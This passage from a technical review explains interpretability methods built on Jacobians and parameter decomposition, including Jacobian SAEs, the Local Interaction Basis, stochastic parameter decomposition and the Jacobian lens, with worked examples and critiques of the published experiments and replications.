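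### Sparsity, reconstruction and training time

Farnik and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They measured sparsity by counting the active entries of J above small thresholds, such as 0.01, and the penalty greatly reduced this count. In Pythia-410M, λ = 0.5 gave the best compromise, with a much sparser Jacobian and only slightly worse performance when the reconstructions replaced the real activations. In the two smaller models, every quality measure got worse when λ rose above 1, and the damage was almost entirely in the output SAE. Automated interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

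In Pythia-410M, the median pair of features had an average absolute derivative of 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.40. Both features in that pair were active on words such as "didn" and "couldn" just before "'t". This connection seems to pass on or strengthen existing information, so a sparse connection does not necessarily represent a new step in the computation.

Training a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds about 9% to the training time.

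### Rescaling and randomized models

Rescaling features could lower the penalty without changing sparsity. Halving an output feature's strength and doubling its decoder direction leaves ŷ unchanged but halves the corresponding row of J. Doubling an input feature's strength and halving its decoder direction likewise halves a column. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by setting every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. An SAE can still lower the penalty by underestimating feature strengths, but this worsens its reconstructions.

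To check whether J had merely shrunk, Farnik and colleagues compared its Lp norms, (Σ|Jᵢⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for different values of p. Higher values give more weight to the largest entries, and the L∞ norm is the absolute value of the largest entry alone. If J has four entries of 1, its L1 norm is 4 and its L∞ norm is 1. Halving every entry halves both norms, while reducing three entries to 0.1 lowers the L1 norm to 1.3 and leaves the L∞ norm at 1. The trained Jacobians did shrink slightly overall, but most of the change came from some entries shrinking much more than the largest ones.

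Counts above a fixed threshold remain hard to compare between models. The median pair's average derivative was 0.0087 in Pythia-70M, more than ten times as large as in Pythia-410M, so a threshold of 0.01 is much stricter for the larger model.

Farnik and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they replaced the models' weights with random ones. Trained models had substantially sparser Jacobians than randomized ones, and the penalty increased sparsity by a larger factor in the trained models. This is useful because Heap and colleagues (2025) had found that ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. But the comparison used absolute thresholds, so here too part of the difference may come from the scale of the derivatives.

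### Are the connections linear?

A derivative near zero rules out a large effect only if the function between the two features is nearly linear. Farnik and colleagues therefore varied one input feature from zero to at least 5, held the others fixed, and recorded one output feature. Of 10,000 such functions, 88% were linear. Another 10% looked like JumpReLU, which is flat up to a threshold and then jumps to a straight line. The remaining 2% had some other shape. Ordinary SAEs produced a smaller share of linear functions.

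In another test, they lowered an input feature by 1, a large step given the median strength of 2.5. In Pythia-410M, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In a sample from Pythia-70M, the figure was 97.5%. For another 2.1%, the derivative was near zero but the output feature changed a lot, usually because the step crossed a jump, which is the error that top-k functions cause at their boundaries.

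The 2.1% is about 21 of the 1,024 active pairs at each token. If the Jacobian has only a few dozen large entries, the missed connections are a substantial share of the total. The 97.7% is easier to achieve than it sounds because most derivatives are tiny, so predicting no change would often be nearly right.

The penalty could even encourage connections that it doesn't count. If an output feature switches on when an input feature crosses a threshold and then keeps a constant strength, its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the penalty misses the dependence. The higher share of linear functions suggests that the SAEs don't lower the penalty mainly in this way.

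Varying one feature at a time also misses interactions between features. For example, the product xy is linear in x for any fixed y, with slope y. At y = 0 the test would correctly find that x has no effect, but at y = 3 the slope is 3. A linear function with a slope of zero therefore shows that the output doesn't depend on x only while the other features keep their current strengths. And the test covers only features that are already active. The derivative for an inactive input feature is zero because of τ_k, so it doesn't show what would happen if the feature became active.

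### An independent benchmark

To test Jacobian SAEs, Fillingham and colleagues ranked the connections between two SAEs with integrated gradients, kept progressively fewer of them, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's output. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better.

Most of their tests used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters. Before training the Jacobian SAEs, they replaced LayerNorm, which makes the Jacobian much harder to compute, with a function that treats each entry separately. Jacobian SAEs scored 24.5% and 9.6% higher than ordinary top-k SAEs in the middle two layers but 14.1% lower in the last. In the first layer they scored about seven times as high, but the score was tiny in absolute terms, which Fillingham and colleagues attribute to poor tuning of λ.

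They also proposed Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's SAE can reuse the features of all earlier layers and adds some of its own. A feature that passes through a layer unchanged then needs only one connection. The improvements over top-k SAEs, summed over layers, were:

| SAE and location | Total score | Score per possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, across an MLP | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Staircase, across an MLP with its residual connection | 19.2% | 59.7% |
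| Staircase, across attention and MLP together | −29.5% | 63.2% |

The last column makes Staircase SAEs look better than they are, because it divides by the number of possible connections, which is higher for their larger dictionaries. As Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge, adding features that are never active would also improve this score. Across attention and MLP together, the total score for Staircase SAEs is worse than for ordinary SAEs, though they could at least be trained in this setting, unlike Jacobian SAEs. The Jacobian method's gain of 8.5% is small, and results from a toy model give little indication of how it would do on a large one.

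### Penalties without derivatives

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) avoids the problem of flat regions by penalizing features' contributions to each neuron's input instead of derivatives. It uses crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct several layers from one shared set of features. At each neuron, the penalty adds up the absolute values of all the contributions except the largest. If three features contribute 3, 1 and −1, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2, even if the neuron is saturated and every derivative through it is zero.

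In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the largest feature supplied on average 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron and token in the second layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance with a moderate penalty, and 10% without a penalty.

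The penalty reduces performance more than the reconstruction error suggests. At the penalty strength that gave the 80% figure, the full reconstruction in that layer recovered only half as much of the model's performance as before. The penalty also serves a different purpose from Jacobian SAEs. It reduces the number of features that share a neuron, but one feature can still affect many output features through many neurons.

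*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains features to predict the sparse features of the next layer, working backward from the model's output. This should discard information that later layers don't use. But accurate prediction doesn't by itself make the connections between features sparse. In the two-dimensional example, the dense Jacobian predicts the output as well as the diagonal one.

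### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues had earlier tried to make interactions sparse without adding features, in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). Their method starts at the last layer and works backward. In each layer, it first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to make the coordinates uncorrelated, give them equal variance, and remove directions in which the activations hardly vary. It then computes the Jacobian to the next layer's features for many inputs, stacks the matrices, and applies singular value decomposition. This gives new coordinates ordered by their effect on the next layer, and the method drops those with almost no effect.

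The same basis must be used for all inputs. In the three-neuron MLP, the input direction with the strongest effect is at 45° for the input (3, 1) and 58° for (−1, 3). Stacking the two Jacobians, without the PCA step, gives a direction at 51°, and neither Jacobian is diagonal in the resulting basis.

On small image classifiers, the method consistently needed fewer connections than PCA alone, and 25 between each pair of layers preserved nearly all of the accuracy. It also found one direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole classifier. On transformers trained to do modular addition, it always needed fewer connections across attention, but did so across the MLP in only three of five models.

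The new basis failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, 80–95% of the connections could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, whether the basis was the new one or PCA. The new basis was slightly better in some layers, but its features were no easier to interpret. The first four directions mostly encoded a token's position, and a random selection of the others made little sense. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, and no rotation can separate that many. SAEs are designed for that case, so the failure is a reason to combine a Jacobian penalty with an SAE, as Farnik and colleagues did a year later.

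### Decomposing the weights

Another approach decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method of *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), writes the full vector of weights θ as a sum of components Pc. For each input, it estimates with gradients how much each component matters. To first order, removing a component changes the metric by

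M(θ − Pc) − M(θ) ≈ −∇_θM·Pc,

which is attribution patching applied to weights. APD then runs the model with only the k components that have the largest attributions and trains them to reproduce the original output. A further penalty on the ranks of the active components' matrices keeps the components simple.

Removing a whole component is a large change, so these estimates have the same problems as attribution patching. For example, if the earlier saturated function is written as 1 − ReLU(1 − w), and the weight w = 2 is the sum of components 1.2 and 0.8, both components get an attribution of zero, although removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Selecting the top k components is also difficult because k must be fixed in advance, and some inputs may need more components than others.

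*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attributions and the choice of k with a trained function that predicts each component's causal importance gc, between 0 and 1, for a given input. It multiplies each component by a random number between gc and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same. A penalty pushes every gc toward zero, so gc stays high only if scaling the component down would change the output.

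In the example, if both components had an importance of zero, w would often fall below 1 and change the output. An importance of 0.83 for the larger component and zero for the smaller is enough to keep w at about 1 or more. The method finds this by reducing the components, so the zero slope doesn't distort the result. It also uses less memory than APD because each component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer, whereas an APD component can be as large as the whole model. The disadvantage is that a mechanism spread over several layers has to be reassembled afterwards by clustering.

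Random reductions can still miss a harmful combination. If the output changes only when ten particular components all fall below half strength, and each has an importance of zero, a random trial finds this about once in 1,024 attempts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the most damaging combination during training. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, this version gave a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders did, and it split features less often. It also found parts of attention layers that span several heads, which Jacobian SAEs can't currently do because they cover only MLPs.

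*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also tested its decomposition by editing the model's weights by hand, which changed the model's predictions about emotions as intended. This checks the decomposition more directly than a sparse graph could, but the model is tiny by current standards. The paper still uses gradient attributions to draw the edges between components, and these edges have not passed the tests of large changes that the components have.

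## Averaging Jacobians over many inputs

Most of the derivatives so far are specific to a single input. Golden's detached Jacobian, for example, reproduces a model's output exactly for one prompt but may be very different for the next. Averaging ordinary Jacobians over many inputs gives a matrix that describes how an activation tends to affect the output, though it isn't exact for any of those inputs.

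Averaging hides effects that change sign. Suppose a feature for "good" raises a film review's predicted rating by 1 per unit of strength, but lowers it by 1 when "not" comes first. The derivatives are +1 and −1, so their average is zero, the same as for a feature that never affects the rating. Kramár and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging the absolute values of their attribution patching estimates. Taking absolute values doesn't work for Jacobians, because without signs they could no longer map one activation to another.

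### Linear relation decoding

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used averaged Jacobians to describe how a model retrieves facts. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", the subject's activation s at a middle layer already contains a lot of information about Miles Davis. The activation o at the end of the prompt, in a late layer, produces the next token, "trumpet". For each relation, such as "plays the instrument", they approximate everything between the two as

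o ≈ Ws + b,

where W is the average of ∂o/∂s over eight subjects and b is the average of o − (∂o/∂s)s. Each of the eight prompts starts with the other seven subjects and their answers, so that the model recognizes the relation.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For each new subject, they checked whether the approximation and the model had the same most likely next token. The two agreed for most subjects in 48% of the relations. Agreement was above 90% for superlatives of adjectives, about 85% for capital cities, and below 50% for people's occupations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

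Linear regression on the same eight subjects did worse. This isn't surprising, since eight pairs of activations can't determine a matrix with millions of entries, whereas each Jacobian contains a slope for every direction.

W predicted changes that were too small. In four relations, moving from one subject to another changed o by 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. Multiplying W by a constant β = 2.25 raised the average agreement from 43% to 59%. Hernandez and colleagues point out that normalization blocks changes in an activation's scale, so W may predict the right direction for a change but the wrong size.

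Activation plateaus may be another reason. If the slope is small at real activations and large between them, an average over real activations will be too small. For example, tanh(1.5s) rises by 1.81 as s goes from −1 to 1, but its slope is 0.27 at both ends, so averaging the slopes there gives a predicted rise of only 0.54. Besides correcting the slope, multiplying W by β also shifts the prediction for an average subject, because b still uses the unscaled W.

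Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the approximation to edit facts. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", they added W†(o′ − o) to the subject's activation, where o′ is the activation that produces "guitar" and W† is a pseudoinverse that ignores directions in which W has little effect. With the best layer and rank for each relation, the model gave the intended answer 81% of the time on average. These edits were 2.25 times as large as the scaled approximation implies, so their success is better evidence for W's directions than for its magnitudes.

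*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that, for morphology, the averaged Jacobian did almost as well without the offset b in GPT-J and Llama-7B.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, average over general text instead of a single relation. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. For each layer, they compute

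J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

averaging over prompts, positions t, and all target positions t′ from t onward. They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then converts an activation h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

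Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that unembeds an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. It works near the end of the network, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction. Suppose the unembedding computes the "web" logit from the first coordinate and the "spider" logit from the second, while an early layer stores "spider" in the first and later layers swap the two coordinates. For an early-layer activation h = (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "web" first. The averaged Jacobian is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which turns h into (1, 3), so the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

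Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers, the J-lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, reports a similar test on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. "Spiders" was the top J-lens token in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

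Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass per sequence for each entry of the final activation. With 4,096 entries, 1,000 sequences take about 4.1 million passes. However, each pass covers every layer and source position, and the result can be reused for any prompt. The official code sums over target positions instead of averaging, as *REVEAL* (2026) also describes. If all sequences have the same length and every pair of positions has equal weight, this only multiplies J_ℓ by a constant, which the normalization removes.

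### The J-space

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a lens vector v for one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that, with RMSNorm, a token's score before the softmax is v·h divided by a number that is the same for all tokens, so the ranking depends only on these dot products (v here includes the normalization's learned scale). According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), v is also the direction in which a small step most increases the token's score before that division, on average. In any one context, a step in another direction may increase it more.

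There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can usually express any activation, and in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few lens vectors can express with nonnegative coefficients. They usually allow up to 25 vectors.

Suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and only one may be used. The activation (4, 3) is in the J-space because it is five times the third vector. For (1, 3), the nearest point in the J-space is (0, 3), which leaves a remainder of (1, 0). For (−4, −3), the nearest point is zero because the coefficients can't be negative.

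In Claude, the J-space part of the activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues compare its role with theories of conscious access in humans, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Applying a derivative to a whole activation

A Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. The linear approximation around a point h₀ is

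F(h) ≈ Jh + [F(h₀) − Jh₀].

The lens uses only Jh and omits the bracketed term, which Hernandez and colleagues keep as b. It therefore treats h as a change from zero, as gradient times input does, and can be inaccurate for the same reason.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical justification in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. Let y = f(h) be the average final activation at the current and later positions. The best linear prediction of y from h has the slope

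W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

If h has a normal distribution and f is smooth and doesn't grow too fast, then a theorem by Stein gives

E[J_f(h)] = W*.

The averaged Jacobian is then the slope of the best linear fit over all activations, even though each derivative describes only a small neighbourhood. The optimal prediction also includes an offset, which the lens omits.

For f(h) = h³ and a standard normal h, the average derivative and the slope of the best line are both 3. But if h is always close to 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, while the best line has a slope of about 1. In the tanh example, the average derivative is smaller than the best line's slope (0.27 versus 0.91). The theorem gives only an approximation for real activations because they aren't normally distributed, and even the best line can't reproduce a curved function.

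Yan and colleagues estimated both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink in layers closer to the output. This may explain why the J-lens gives mostly noise in early layers. However, their formula for the total error adds the squared difference between the two slope matrices to a squared prediction error. This is correct only if the activations have unit covariance; otherwise the slope difference has to be weighted by their covariance. The agreement they report between theory and measurement is therefore weaker support for the theory than it seems.

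More fundamentally, this justification conflicts with Gurnee and colleagues' reason for preferring the J-lens to the tuned lens, which is that regression-like training gives worse results. If J_ℓ were equal to the best linear fit, the J-lens would itself be a form of linear regression. The tuned lens fits a linear map and an offset at each layer to match the model's output, and it tends to show the eventual answer too early, skipping the intermediate steps.

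Nanda's explanation, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), is that regression also picks up concepts that later layers will compute from the activation. A tiny change barely affects the nonlinear operations, so the Jacobian mostly transmits concepts already in the activation. Because the lens is linear before normalization, it adds up these effects over all the features in h. On this view, the lens isn't meant to predict the output, so its predictive accuracy matters less than whether it identifies the concepts the model uses.

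That has to be tested by experiment, and the experiments don't establish that derivatives are essential. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" that doesn't use derivatives. It averages the activations from just before the model produces a given word, subtracts the overall mean, and multiplies by the inverse covariance. For single-token concepts, it did about as well as the J-lens, though like the J-lens it sometimes skipped to the answer.

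### Comparison with other lenses

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They checked how highly each lens ranked the concept at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations, and larger for translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last. Removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

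The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. That fits its purpose, so we can't use next-token prediction to test whether the lens works.

They also varied how they computed the lens:

- With only 10 sequences, it already beat both alternatives, and using up to 1,000 brought modest further gains.
- Computing the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output, instead of the last layer's, slightly improved the detection of intermediate concepts. They made this the default for Sonnet 4.5.
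- Holding attention patterns fixed gave similar readouts and sometimes stronger causal effects.
- Using the median of the Jacobians instead of the mean made little difference.

The result for attention makes sense if those effects cancel when averaged. When a feature changes where a head attends, the information the head retrieves depends on the rest of the prompt, so the effect on any particular token may be positive in one context and negative in another.

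Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from including future tokens. A model may retrieve "basketball" as soon as it processes "Michael Jordan", many words before it has to output "basketball". Including future tokens also complicates the comparison with the tuned lens, which differs from the J-lens both in how it fits the map and in which tokens it targets.

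Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a token to itself or its neighbours, while others involved a few positions that affected, or were affected by, many others. A few large values can make the average over positions misleading. If nine pairs have a derivative of 0.1 and one has −5, the average is −0.41, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten. But keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts in their tests, so the large values seem to contain much of the useful information.

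### Interventions

A readable list of words doesn't prove that the model uses them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging the strengths of two lens vectors in an activation and running the rest of the model. If V has the two vectors as columns, the strengths are c = V†h, and the new activation is

h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the two entries of c. If "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and "ant" is (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5). On the web-spinning prompt, this swap changed the answer from "8" to "6".

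On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the corresponding new answer in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. That counts against the explanation that the swap works because the vector for "ant" already contains some of the answer, "6".

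In another test, Gurnee and colleagues represented each intermediate concept by its average activation over several prompts, minus the average for all concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 questions, the success rates were:

| What was swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the average activation | 61% |
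| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 6% |

These results are strong because they come from large changes and full forward passes rather than a linear estimate. They show that the lens finds directions the model uses, but not that Jh has the right size.

The same swap works better for some questions than for others. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged concepts such as France and China in prompts that asked for different facts about them. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

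Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports the effect of removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

### Limits and replications

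The lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other, and at some positions the top tokens make no sense. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to detect them. They also don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model's plans, since a well-practised behaviour might not use the J-space.

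Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the paper, replicated its main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the objection about "ant" and "6" is harder to dismiss there. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. He also expects errors to matter more in interventions, because strengthening a lens vector also strengthens its noise.

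A LessWrong post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. With the J-lens, the correct answer ranked 11,184th in the first layer, and its rank reached single digits only in the last layer tested. The original paper also found the J-lens worse at predicting the next token, so poor ranks for the model's answer are consistent with it. But the post reports that the J-lens also performed worse on a task where its theory predicts an advantage. The number of sequences is an unlikely cause, since fitting the lens on 150 instead of 30 hardly changed the results, and 10 were enough for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may be too small to rely on intermediate concepts, or the implementation may differ from the original.

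*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that recording the activation that enters a layer, instead of the one that leaves it, gives the neighbouring layer's Jacobian. The result has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published lens, so a researcher could mistake the error for noise.
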